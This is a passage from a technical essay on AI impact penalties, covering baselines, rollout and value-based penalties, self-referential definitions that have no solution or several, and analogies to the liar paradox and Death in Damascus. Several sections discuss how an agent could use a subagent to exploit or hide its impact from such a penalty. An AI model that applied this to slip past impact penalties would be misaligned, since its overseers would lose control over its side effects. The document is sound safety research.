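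Armstrong set this version aside because it becomes an inaction baseline once a subagent exists. But if the agent builds no subagent, the two baselines can differ greatly.

The vase on the conveyor belt shows how the choice of rollout policy changes the penalty. As before, γ is 0.9, a whole vase within reach is worth 1, and a vase on the belt breaks after two steps. With an inaction rollout, putting the vase on the belt gave D = |0.19 − 1| = 0.81. Now suppose the robot only needs a free hand for a moment, and its policy is to lift the vase off again at the next step. Under that policy the vase never breaks and both rollout values are 1, so D_rollout is 0 and the robot isn't penalised for an accident it is about to prevent. Rolling out the agent's own policy also helps on the winding road, where each inaction rollout contained a crash that no actual driver would allow.

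Now suppose the robot's policy is to put the vase on the belt and leave it there. The rollout after the action is worth 0.19, as before. After ∅ the robot still has the vase in its hand, but π then makes it put the vase on the belt one step later. That rollout is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271

so D_rollout is |0.19 − 0.271| = 0.081, a tenth of the penalty under inaction. The robot destroys the vase in both courses of events, and the penalty measures only the one-step delay.

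Krakovna proposed a different use for agent-policy rollouts. She wanted a penalty with the Markov property, meaning that an agent can calculate it from the previous state without knowing how it reached that state. A penalty that uses inaction from the start as its baseline lacks this property, because the agent must know how many steps have passed to find the right baseline state. She suggested either picking a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or calculating one penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout.

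A reader named Flo pointed out that the second penalty depends on the agent's complete policy. The usual reason for wanting the Markov property is to make standard reinforcement learning easier to apply, and Flo could not see how such a penalty would help. Krakovna answered that the designer could estimate it by sampling: choose a whole number N at random, run both policies for N steps and compare the two final states. In symbols,

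D_start(π) = average over N of d(state after N steps of π, state after N steps of ∅)

where d is any measure of the deviation between two states. For the robot that leaves the vase on the belt, the vase is broken in one state and whole in the other whenever N is 3 or more. The penalty does not shrink to a one-step delay, because here π supplies only the course of events under judgement and inaction remains the baseline.

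Krakovna also explains in her reply that an inaction rollout needs only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts the outcome of ∅ in each state. A rollout of the agent's policy needs a complete model, because the policy may call for any action. She advised designers without a complete model to use her first remedy. Armstrong's version also needs a complete model, and it needs new rollouts for every action the agent considers, whereas D_start needs them only at the start. The rollout results also go out of date whenever training changes π.

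### The value

The last place for π is the value:

D_value(s,a) = |Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,∅)|

The penalty measures how much R someone could achieve if it uses V*, and how much R will come about while the agent does its task if it uses V^π. In the second case, no one, real or imagined, is trying to obtain R.

Suppose the robot that holds the storeroom key switches its policy from fetching a mop to emptying the room. If R counts the goods that leave the storeroom, V^π rises sharply while V* stays the same.

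Turner and colleagues' reason for drawing auxiliary functions at random no longer holds under V^π. They rely on a correlation between an agent's abilities, which gives no reason to expect a similar correlation between the amounts of R the agent happens to produce under different random functions. Designers who use V^π would probably have to choose functions that respond to things people care about, or use a great many functions. With enough of them, the penalty would resemble twenty billion questions. For example, if R is 1 for every step on which the air pressure in Dhaka is normal, Q^π is the expected discounted number of such steps, given what the agent is going to do.

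However, V^π is easier to estimate than V*. An agent can learn V^π by recording how much R it collects during ordinary operation, provided that it sometimes tries ∅ to estimate both terms. To learn V*, it has to work out separately how to pursue each auxiliary function R well.

The agent chooses π to maximise R0 − ωD, and D now depends on π, so the definition may have no solution or several.

### A maximiser with a penalty of its own

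Neither Gurkenglas nor Armstrong turned the suggestion to subtract ωD from every R into an equation. One reconstruction keeps the imagined agent that pursues R and subtracts an impact penalty from its reward at each step:

Q†(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV†(s_a)

D†(s,a) = |Q†(s,a) − Q†(s,∅)|

V†(s) = max over b of [Q†(s,b) − ωD†(s,b)]

The real agent then maximises R0 − ωD†. If ω is 0 in the last line, the imagined agent is the ordinary hypothetical maximiser and V† is V*.

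Other reconstructions are possible. A more literal reading of "every R" would subtract ωD† in the first line as well. D† would then be defined in terms of itself, and the equation sometimes has no solution when ω is above 1. Gurkenglas also suggested the R-maximising action as the baseline and, just after that, described this idea as a way to calculate the baseline. Gurkenglas may therefore have wanted the penalised maximiser to choose the comparison action too.

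The off-switch example, in which the ordinary penalty was small, suggests a reason to want such a penalty. If ω is large, a penalised maximiser that takes over after one step of waiting would leave the switch alone and be shut down. Disabling the switch immediately would then be penalised for roughly the difference between running forever and being switched off.

This penalty is circular because D† and V† depend on each other, but the circularity involves only the imagined agent. The real agent's policy does not appear in the equations, so a designer could in principle solve them before building the real agent. D_value cannot be calculated this way because it depends on the policy it helps determine. The imagined agent still pursues R while the real one pursues R0, so a subagent that can detect this difference may be able to exploit D†, as it does the original penalty.

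The two approaches become almost the same if the designer sets R equal to R0, as Turner proposed for other reasons. The imagined agent and the real one then have the same reward and the same penalty, so predicting what the imagined agent would do also predicts what the real agent will do. V† still differs from V^π because V† is the return after penalties, while V^π includes only the reward.

### Reference policies fixed in advance

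A designer who wants a more realistic baseline than inaction can choose a reference policy before training and keep it fixed, instead of using the agent's own policy. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows in detail how this works.

One approach starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. It therefore gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible states. If the shortest route to the goal takes n steps, the future task is worth γ^n. An agent that has broken a vase can never reach a state in which the vase holds flowers, so it loses that part of the bonus.

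On its own, the bonus encourages interference, since the agent keeps more future tasks open by taking the sushi from the hungry person. To prevent this, the designer supplies a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing. After T steps of the real task, the method works out where the world would be after T steps of π′ from the starting state, and places an imagined reference agent there. The real agent and the reference agent then both head for the goal by the best route, in imagination, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The future task pays only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world it is therefore worth

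γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

where n is the real agent's distance from the goal and n′ is the reference agent's.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent is three steps from the goal, so the task is worth at most 0.73. If the real agent has moved things around and now needs five steps, it gets 0.59, a loss of 0.14. If it needs only one step, it still gets 0.73, so it gains nothing by improving on the baseline. If the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent never reaches a goal that involves the sushi. The task is then worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to seize the dish.

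The proof that the method avoids interference in deterministic worlds uses the same fact. The maximum of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn more than γ^n′ for any future task at any step. An agent that follows π′ earns exactly that, so without a task reward it has no reason to depart from π′. The argument is harder in worlds with chance events. The paper's example is a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%, so the right comparison is with what would have happened on this occasion, not with an average. A simulator can reproduce the occasion by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

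Their experiments tested the baseline policy in small gridworlds. An agent that calculated the bonus exactly interfered with the sushi once per episode without the baseline policy and never with it. For agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network, the policy reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. The number of side effects in the other worlds was the same either way, so the baseline policy did not weaken the rest of the method.

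The paper runs π′ from the start of the episode because a stepwise baseline can remove the agent's reason to repair damage, as in Filan's example of the open door and the wind. If π′ runs from the start, the door is never open in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close it. However, this choice brings back the problem of an agent that rescues a vase and then destroys it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this with a task reward for every state in which the vase is safe.

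The method contains no self-reference, because the designer fixes π′ and the future tasks beforehand, and the imagined agents take the best routes to their goals, not the routes π would take. The bonus is therefore an ordinary function of the state and the time step. In the experiments, each agent that calculated the bonus exactly learned the policy that a direct calculation had found optimal. The method still measures ability, not behaviour. In deterministic worlds it gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so Armstrong's result that a subagent cannot hide a loss of ability should carry over.

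The designer still has to choose π′. The paper specifies only that the policy should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a separate, "dumber" policy and comparing each action with what that policy would do in the same state. The penalised agent would then amount to an improvement on the dumb policy. The self-driving car would be compared with a policy that steers, and because that policy is trained separately, it would not change with the agent.

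Current AI systems already use another kind of fixed reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of language models penalise the trained model for departing from a base policy, which is a purely predictive model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action but does not measure the actions' effects on the world. The "I" in the title refers to a trusted policy, not the agent under training, so this method is not circular either. However, Cohen and colleagues find a weakness in the method when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor.

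### The one-use button

The button example from the notation section is small enough that we can compare the values exactly. From here on, γ is 0.9, ω is 5, and pressing the button ends the episode. Both rewards for the press are still 1, and doing ∅ never incurs a penalty.

Since nothing follows a press, its auxiliary return is 1 under every version of the penalty. The versions differ only in the assumed behaviour after ∅. With the hypothetical maximiser, waiting is worth 0.9, as before. Under V^π, waiting is also worth 0.9 if the agent itself would press at the next step, but 0 if it would never press.

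| Who acts after ∅ | Auxiliary return after ∅ | D for pressing | Penalty (5D) | Task reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical maximiser (V*) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that would press next step (V^π) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that would never press (V^π) | 0 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Penalised maximiser (V†) | 0 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The penalty under V* is the same for every agent. Under V^π, the penalty for the same press is ten times as large if the agent would otherwise have left the button alone. If the agent would have pressed it n steps later, D is 1 − 0.9^n. For five steps, D is 0.41 and the penalty is about 2.

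The last row comes from the reconstruction of Gurkenglas's proposal. Let v be the value V† of the unpressed button. For the imagined agent, waiting is worth 0.9v and pressing is worth 1 − 5 × (1 − 0.9v), where 5 is the weight of the penalty. Pressing is better only if v is above 1.11, which is impossible because the button never gives more than 1. The imagined agent therefore never presses, and v is 0. Without the penalty, it would maximise R by pressing the button, which is the only source of R.

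These figures use Q-values, which give a low penalty to the agent that would press anyway. If the designer instead compares the values of the resulting states, the two V^π rows swap. The ended episode has value 0. If the agent would press on the next step, the state with the button unpressed has value 1, so D is 1 and the penalty is 5. If the agent would never press, that state has value 0, so D is 0 and pressing incurs no penalty.

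## When the definition has no solution or several

The figures for the one-use button were calculated by assuming how the agent would behave, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the penalty. If the agent would never press the button, and the designer compares only the values of the resulting states, pressing incurs no penalty. Without a penalty, pressing is worth 1, so the agent should press the button, which contradicts the assumption that it never would.

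Let D_π be the penalty the designer calculates from policy π. The agent looks for the policy that earns the highest discounted sum of R0 − ωD_π. If that policy is π, then π is a fixed point. If another policy earns more, the designer has calculated the penalty from a policy that the agent would not follow under it.

Anyone who knows π and the environment can work out what the agent would go on to do, and so calculate D_π. But the definition also requires π to be the best policy under its own penalty. There may be no policy that meets this requirement, or several.

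Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same demand in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars that other drivers know to be careful. The other drivers cut them off more often, so careful driving works less well as the cars' policy than as an occasional experiment. A related field, performative reinforcement learning, calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes that a deterministic performatively stable policy may not exist unless the environment responds smoothly enough to changes in the policy. An own-behaviour baseline is a special case in which the policy changes the reward function, through the penalty, but not the rest of the environment.

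Definitions with no solution, or with several, have the same structure as two old puzzles about truth. The liar is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so neither value fits. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". Both values fit, and nothing outside the sentence favours either. The one-use button can produce either puzzle, depending on how the designer calculates D.

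### Case A: counting the immediate reward

As before, γ is 0.9, ω is 5, a press ends the episode and ∅ incurs no penalty. Let v be the value V^π of the state in which the button is unpressed. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in a given state, so there are only two such policies. The agent either presses at once, which gives v = 1, or never presses, which gives v = 0.

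In Case A the designer compares Q-values, which include the auxiliary reward for the press itself. Pressing has an auxiliary return of 1 and waiting has one of 0.9v, so

D = |1 − 0.9v|

Suppose the designer assumes that the agent presses at once. D is then 0.1 and, as in the earlier table, pressing at once earns 0.5 after the penalty. Waiting a step and then pressing would earn 0.45, and never pressing would earn 0, so the agent presses at once, as the designer assumed.

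Now suppose the designer assumes that the agent never presses. Then D is 1, and the agent earns −4 if it presses and 0 if it never does. It therefore never presses, and the designer's assumption is again correct.

Both policies are fixed points, so this case is like the truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", which is consistent whether we call it true or false. Both agents have the same rewards, weight and button, and the definition doesn't determine which one the designer will get.

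One fixed point earns 0.5 and the other earns 0. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes performatively optimal policies from stable ones. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when its own effect on the environment is included, while a stable policy need only be the best response to the environment it has already shaped. In Case A, never pressing is stable but not optimal. The idle agent is unlikely to discover this by experiment, because a single trial press earns −4 as long as the designer calculates D from its idle policy.

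Most methods in the field look for a stable policy by repeated retraining, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Each round finds the best policy for the environment that the previous round's policy created. For the button, each round calculates D from the previous policy and trains the agent on that penalty. In Case A, retraining keeps whichever of the two policies it starts with.

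### Case B: comparing only the next states

In Case B the designer compares the values of the states that follow. After a press the episode is over, and its value is 0. After ∅ the button is still unpressed, with value v. So

D = |0 − v| = v

If the designer assumes that the agent presses at once, then v = 1, the penalty is 5, and pressing earns −4, so the agent should wait. If the designer assumes that the agent never presses, then v = 0, there is no penalty, and pressing earns 1, so the agent should press. As in the liar paradox, each assumption implies its opposite, so neither deterministic stationary policy is a fixed point.

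Repeated retraining now alternates forever between pressing and never pressing. Bell and colleagues prove something similar for agents that learn by estimating the return of each action. Such an agent can settle only on a policy that they call ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected return given that policy. For the button, a ratifiable policy is a fixed point. An agent in Case B that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate, and experiments less and less, could settle only on one of the two deterministic policies. Neither is ratifiable, so the agent never settles.

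Case B still has a best deterministic stationary policy if we count the policy's effect on the penalty. Never pressing earns 0, and pressing at once earns −4. But an agent that never presses faces no penalty, so it has a reason to press.

The words "deterministic" and "stationary" both matter, because a policy that presses with the right probability at every step can be a fixed point, and so can a policy that depends on a clock. Suppose the agent plans to press on step 0 and, if the button is still unpressed, on steps 17, 34 and so on. On step 0, the next planned press is so far off that v after waiting is only 0.9^16, or 0.185. The penalty is 0.93, so the press earns a net 0.07. One step later, the penalty would be 1.03 and the press would lose a net 0.03. The agent therefore does best to press only on the steps it had planned.

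### Why the bookkeeping matters

As v rises, D falls in Case A, where D = 1 − 0.9v, but rises in Case B, where D = v.

An agent that was going to press the button would have collected the auxiliary reward anyway. If the designer counts that reward when it arrives, pressing now changes almost nothing, because the agent gets the same reward one step earlier. For an agent that would have left the button alone, collecting the reward is a large departure from the baseline. In Case A, the penalty is therefore low for what the agent was going to do and high for anything else, so pressing and not pressing are both self-consistent.

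If the designer ignores the reward for the press itself, only the later loss from using up the button counts. An agent that was about to press loses a reward it was going to collect, so D is high and the penalty discourages the press. An agent that would never have pressed loses nothing by pressing, so the penalty is zero. Each behaviour therefore produces a penalty that favours the other.

Choosing between Q-values and state values changes only the size of D when the baseline is a hypothetical maximiser, but if the baseline is the agent's own behaviour, the choice also determines whether the definition has several solutions or none.

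The fixed points also depend on the penalty weight ω. In Case A, pressing at once is a fixed point if its penalty, 0.1ω, is below 1, and never pressing is a fixed point if the penalty of ω is above 1. In Case B, pressing at once is a fixed point only if ω is below 1, and never pressing is not a fixed point for any positive ω.

| Weight ω | Fixed points in Case A | Fixed points in Case B |
|---|---|---|
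| Below 1 | Press | Press |
| Between 1 and 10 | Press; never press | None |
| Above 10 | Never press | None |

This causes problems for the tuning method that Naiff and Goel describe, in which the designer starts with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and then lowers it. In Case B no such starting weight exists, because a policy of doing nothing removes the penalty for pressing, however large ω is. In Case A the designer can start above 10, but if the agent is retrained from its last policy at each new weight, it stays idle down to 1. If the designer then raises the weight, the agent keeps pressing up to 10. Between 1 and 10, the agent's behaviour depends on its history as well as on the weight.

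For weights below 1, and in Case A also for weights above 10, the designer can work out what the agent will do without first assuming anything about its behaviour. Logicians draw a similar distinction between sentences that are grounded and sentences that are not. The philosopher Saul Kripke assigned truth values in stages, starting with sentences that do not mention truth, such as "Snow is white", and going on to sentences about those, such as "'Snow is white' is true". The process stops at what he called the minimal fixed point, and a sentence that has a value there is grounded. Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Notes to Liar Paradox* that there are many other fixed points, and that a sentence can have a value in one of them without being grounded. For example, the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", gets no value in the stages, but one can consistently make it either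 true or false afterwards.

The button example is similar. If ω is 0.5, the penalty cannot exceed 0.5 in either case, so the designer can conclude that pressing is worthwhile without assuming anything about the agent. If ω is above 10 in Case A, the penalty always exceeds 1, because D is never below 0.1, and the designer can likewise conclude that the agent will never press. If ω is 5, the penalty in Case A is between 0.5 and 5, and whether it exceeds the reward of 1 depends only on the agent's choice.

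### A penalty inside its own definition

Gurkenglas's suggestion to subtract ωD from every R produces the circle in a single equation, if we read it literally. Take one action of the imagined agent that pursues R. Let c be the amount by which this action changes the imagined agent's return compared with ∅, before any penalty on the action itself, and treat the later course of events as settled. The penalty lowers the return from the action by ωD, and D is the size of the difference that results:

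D = |c − ωD|

Suppose ω = 5 and the action is a gain, with c = 1. Then D = 1/6 is a solution, because 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. D = 1/4 is also a solution, because 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, whose absolute value is 1/4. In the second solution, the penalty of 5/4 turns the gain into a net loss of 1/4, and the size of that loss is the same D from which the penalty was calculated.

Suppose the action is a loss, with c = −1. The equation becomes D = 1 + 5D, which no positive D can satisfy. A loss of 1 leads to a penalty of 5, which raises the total loss to 6 and the penalty to 30, and so on without end. The liar instead alternates between two values, but in both cases the designer is left without a definition.

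If the weight ω is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for every c. A small enough weight also avoids both failures in the button example.

### A subagent that watches for the best move

The circle can also arise through the environment, even if the designer leaves π out of the penalty and uses an ordinary hypothetical maximiser. In Armstrong's gridworld with two buttons, the subagent is instructed to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not optimising R. In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Gurkenglas objected that this instruction is circular because what optimises R depends on the subagent. Gurkenglas wanted Armstrong either to prove that a non-circular implementation exists or to switch to modal logic.

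Armstrong first replied that the agent wrote the subagent's program, so it knows how the subagent will react and can choose the best action for R accordingly, and that the subagent can run the same calculation to check on the agent. He added that the subagent might read the agent's mind. This reply does not remove the circle by itself, because the program contains the condition "not optimising R", and the agent cannot tell which of its moves meet this condition until it knows how the subagent will react to them.

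His next reply is better. As long as the subagent gets out of the way when the agent starts to move, walking towards the red button is always the only best policy for R. The subagent does not have to know anything about optimality, because the agent only has to give it a program that reacts differently to different movements.

We can check this with the earlier numbers. An agent that walks straight to the red button reaches it in eight turns and gets a return of 0.43. If it hesitates for one turn, the subagent leaves for the blue button and never touches the red one, so the agent's best option is then to walk the eight turns, for a return of 0.39. Walking at once would also be better if the subagent stayed idle throughout. The agent can therefore replace "not optimising R" in the program with "not walking towards the red button". The new condition is not circular, and in this world the same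 moves satisfy both conditions.

The reply shows that a consistent program exists in Armstrong's gridworld, which is enough for his argument about subagents there, but it doesn't show that his instruction describes a program in every world. The instruction works in the gridworld because nothing the subagent does changes which of the agent's moves is best. This is partly because the inaction baseline requires the subagent to leave the red button alone.

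Without that restriction, the instruction can fail in the same gridworld. In an invented variation, the subagent looks only at the agent's first move. If that move was optimal for R, it stays idle for good, and if not, it presses the red button on the third turn, which is worth 0.73. The agent can walk or wait, and there are three possibilities:

- If only walking is optimal, waiting makes the subagent press the button. Waiting then returns 0.73 and walking 0.43, so walking is not optimal.
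- If only waiting is optimal, walking makes the subagent press the button. Walking then returns 0.73 and waiting at most 0.39, so waiting is not optimal.
- If both are optimal, the subagent stays idle either way. Walking then returns 0.43 and waiting 0.39, so waiting is not optimal.

No answer is consistent. V* is the return of the optimal policy for R, so it is also undefined here, as is an AUP penalty that depends on it.

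### A machine that pays for the wrong choice

An even simpler invented example replaces the gridworld with a machine that has a left and a right lever. The agent pulls one lever, and the machine is the only source of R. It gives 1 for whichever lever is not R-optimal and 0 for the other. If the levers tie, the left one counts as optimal.

Neither lever can consistently be the optimal one, because the machine pays for the other lever, which makes that one optimal instead. The levers can't tie either, because the machine then counts the left one as optimal and pays for the right one, which breaks the tie.

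Without the rule about ties, the machine could escape the paradox by paying for neither lever, on the ground that neither is worse than the other. The levers would then really tie. People have tried to escape the liar paradox in a similar way, by classing the liar sentence as neither true nor false. The usual reply is to change the sentence to "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives an argument about this version that doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or not true. If the sentence were true, it would not be true, which is a contradiction, so it is not true. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true.

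If the machine instead pays for the optimal lever, the definition has two solutions. If the left lever is optimal, the machine pays for pulling it, which keeps it optimal, and the same holds for the right lever. A tie is still impossible, because the machine would break it by paying for the left lever.

Nobody could build the machine that pays for the worse lever. Any real machine runs a program that fixes a payment for each lever, which makes the better-paid lever optimal. Anyone who tries to build the specified machine will end up with one that misidentifies the optimal lever. Similarly, a real version of the subagent that presses the red button would do something definite, but not always what Armstrong's wording requires.

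The levers also differ from Case B of the button, where D depends on what the agent does, so the agent can change D by changing its policy. The machine reacts to which lever is best, whichever one the agent pulls, so choosing at random would not help.

The closest precedent for such a machine comes from philosophy. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, imagines a man called Adam who can take either one box containing $10 or two such boxes. A completely trustworthy Mr Z. tells him that he will get a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but the bonus would make it rational, so Adam would not earn the bonus. The same reasoning applies if he then takes two boxes as the "irrational" choice. Whichever he chooses, the other choice then seems better. Gaifman compares this to the liar paradox.

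His counterpart to the truth-teller is a bonus for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both. If he had to pay someone $11 to open the second box, doing so would be irrational, because the box holds only $10, and he would forfeit the bonus.

Gaifman's solution is to leave the bonus out of Adam's deliberation in both stories. Adam then takes both boxes, because $20 is more than $10. Mr Z.'s statement still has meaning for everyone else, since an onlooker can tell afterwards whether Adam met the condition, and someone who took one box on a whim would qualify. The same solution would defeat the purpose of an impact penalty, because an agent that left D out of its deliberation would press the button in both Case A and Case B, at any weight, just as it would with no penalty.

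### Death in Damascus

Case B has the same pattern as a problem in decision theory that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting there. Whichever city the man expects to be in, he should choose the other.

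In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, the agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting Death. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 0.5, so no deterministic policy is a fixed point. Case A corresponds to a different example in their paper, a game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent. Both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, although b gives half the reward. An agent that expects its opponent to choose b loses by switching to a on its own, just as the idle agent in Case A loses by pressing once.

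Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* examines theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do. In the button example, Case A fits the description of a self-reinforcing decision and Case B that of a self-frustrating one.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) adds a $1,000 cost for fleeing and compares two ways of reasoning. An agent that follows causal decision theory imagines changing its action while holding fixed everything the action does not cause, including Death's prediction. If it expects to stay, it therefore wants to leave, as though Death could predict everything about it except this last decision. An agent that follows the paper's own theory treats the prediction as changing along with the decision. It concludes that Death will find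 it in either city, so it stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

An agent with the button in Case B can reason in the same two ways. If it treats D as fixed, it always prefers the action it was not going to take. If it treats D as changing with its policy, it compares −4 for pressing with 0 for never pressing, and doesn't press the button. The story assumes that Death is an excellent predictor, which one may doubt, but the designer's formula doesn't depend on prediction, because the agent's policy is one of its inputs.

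## Removing the circle by ordering or by chance

In Case B, an agent that always presses should wait, and an agent that never presses should press. This contradiction depends on the agent treating every step alike. If the episode has a known last step, the agent can act differently depending on how much time remains, and the designer can work out its behaviour by starting at the last step and going backwards.

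### A known last step

Backward induction chooses the last action first and works back to the first, choosing each action in light of the later ones. It suits an own-behaviour penalty because Q^π(s,a) and Q^π(s,∅) depend on π only after the present action. When the designer reaches a step, all later behaviour is already fixed, so D can be computed. The resulting policy is a fixed point, since at every step it takes the best action under the penalty computed from that same policy.

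As before, γ is 0.9 and ω is 5. In Case B, D for pressing is v, the auxiliary value of the state after waiting. On the last step nothing follows, so v is 0 and the agent presses for a reward of 1. One step earlier, v is 1 because the agent is about to press, so pressing would earn −4. With each step further back, v shrinks because the coming press is further away, until pressing at once becomes worthwhile again.

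| Steps left after this one | v after waiting | Pressing earns | Waiting is worth | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | presses |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.9 | waits |
| 17 | 0.185 | 0.073 | 0.167 | waits |
| 18 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.150 | presses |
| 19 | 1 | −4 | 0.150 | waits |
| 34 | 0.206 | −0.029 | 0.031 | waits |
| 35 | 0.185 | 0.073 | 0.028 | presses |

The agent presses with 0, 18, 35, 52, 69 … steps left, and from 18 onwards the gap is always 17. Its first decision therefore depends on the exact length of the episode. With 35 steps left it presses at once, with 36 it waits one step, and with 34 it waits sixteen. This dependence continues however long the episode is, so the policies for finite episodes don't converge to a single policy for the endless problem. They do converge if we take only every seventeenth length. Lengths 35, 52, 69 and so on give a clock policy like the one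 in the previous section, which presses on steps 0, 17, 34 and so on. The other lengths give the same policy with the pressing steps shifted, so there are 17 different limits.

This sensitivity goes away when the weight is small. If ω is 0.5, the agent presses when it has 0, 5, or at least 7 steps left, so in any long episode it presses immediately.

In Case A, the agent never presses the button, however long the episode is. On the last step v is 0, D is 1 and pressing earns −4, so the agent does not press. That makes v equal to 0 on the step before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. Pressing at once is also a fixed point of the endless problem and earns 0.5, but the assumption that nothing happens after the end rules it out. Suppose instead that the designers will press the button themselves one step after the episode ends, and R counts that press. Waiting on the last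 step then has an auxiliary return of 0.9, D is 0.1, and the agent presses at every step. The designers' press therefore determines whether the agent presses on the first step, even if the episode lasts a thousand steps.

Backward induction also needs a penalty that depends only on later behaviour, and not every variant has one. If we combine V^π with Gurkenglas's idea that inaction takes no time, D for pressing in Case B becomes the value of the present state, which includes the present choice. On the last step that value is 1 if the agent presses and 0 if it does not, so the liar paradox arises within a single step and the induction has no later step to start from. Krakovna's penalty at the start of the episode, which compares a rollout of the whole policy with inaction, has a similar problem.

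The deadline must also be certain, or at least have an upper limit. If an episode ends with a probability of 1% after each step, there is no last possible step. The chance of ending only acts as a slightly lower discount factor, so the circle remains.

### Levels of agents

A designer who has no deadline can instead define the agents in order. The level-0 agent has no penalty. The level-1 agent's penalty is computed from what the level-0 agent would go on to do, the level-2 agent's from what the level-1 agent would do, and so on. Each penalty depends only on behaviour the designer has already worked out, so every level has a solution.

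For the button, this gives the same sequence as repeated retraining, except that the designer can calculate it before building anything. In Case A, every level presses immediately, as the level-0 agent does. If the designer starts with an idle agent instead, every level stays idle. In Case B, the levels alternate forever between pressing immediately (level 0) and never pressing (level 1).

The designer can also stop at a chosen level. Level 1 is well defined and resembles Turner's proposal to compare the agent with a separate, "dumber" policy, but the baseline is then another agent's behaviour. In Case B, the level-1 agent is penalised as though it would otherwise press at the next step, which it never does.

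An agent without a penalty is also a poor baseline. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which a vase is whole, and the level-0 agent is about to walk into the vase and break it. Breaking the vase now instead of one step later gives D = 1. If the baseline were an agent that would leave the vase alone, D would be 10.

The alternation in Case B arises because each level jumps all the way to the best response. Suppose instead that each level moves the probability of pressing only 1% of the way from the previous level's value towards the best response. Starting from 1, the probability falls for about 370 levels, until it drops below 1/41 (about 0.0244). Pressing then becomes worthwhile, so the probability rises by about 0.01 and then starts to fall again. With smaller moves, the probability stays closer to 1/41.

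### Pressing at random

An agent that presses with a probability of exactly 1/41 at every step is a fixed point in Case B. To see why, let p be the probability of pressing. Then

v = p + (1 − p) × 0.9v

so v = p / (0.1 + 0.9p). An agent has no objection to choosing at random only if pressing and waiting are equally good. If they are equally good at every step, the agent might as well wait forever, which earns 0, so pressing must earn 0 too:

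1 − 5v = 0

This gives v = 0.2 and p = 1/41. For other values of γ and any weight ω above 1, the same steps give p = (1 − γ) / (ω − γ).

The definition now has a solution, but the penalty hardly restrains the agent. The agent is certain to press the button eventually. It waits 40 steps on average and has about a 92% chance of pressing within 100 steps. Its expected task reward and expected penalty are both 0.2. Raising ω to 50 lowers p to 1/491, so the agent takes longer on average but is still certain to press. If the button represented an irreversible action, the penalty would only delay that action.

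Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that a fixed point of this kind exists in many cases besides the button. Suppose a rule assigns to each point x of a closed, bounded and convex set a non-empty convex subset f(x) of the same set. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) Suppose also that the rule has a closed graph, which means that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in f(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in f(x). Then some point x belongs to its own f(x).

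Take an environment with finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor below 1. The points are the randomised stationary policies, which give a probability for every action in every state. They form a closed, bounded and convex set. For each policy π, let f(π) be the set of all policies that are optimal when the penalty D_π is held fixed. The conditions hold for the following reasons:

- f(π) is never empty, because with D_π fixed this is an ordinary decision problem, and every such problem has an optimal stationary policy.
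- f(π) is convex, because a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only the best actions in each state, and a mixture of two such policies also uses only best actions.
- The graph is closed, because V^π changes continuously with π, and D_π and the value of each action change continuously with it. An action that is best all along a converging sequence of policies is therefore still best at the limit.

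So some policy belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it a fixed point. In Case B, f contains only "press" when p is below 1/41 and only "never press" when p is above 1/41. When p is exactly 1/41, f contains every probability, including 1/41 itself.

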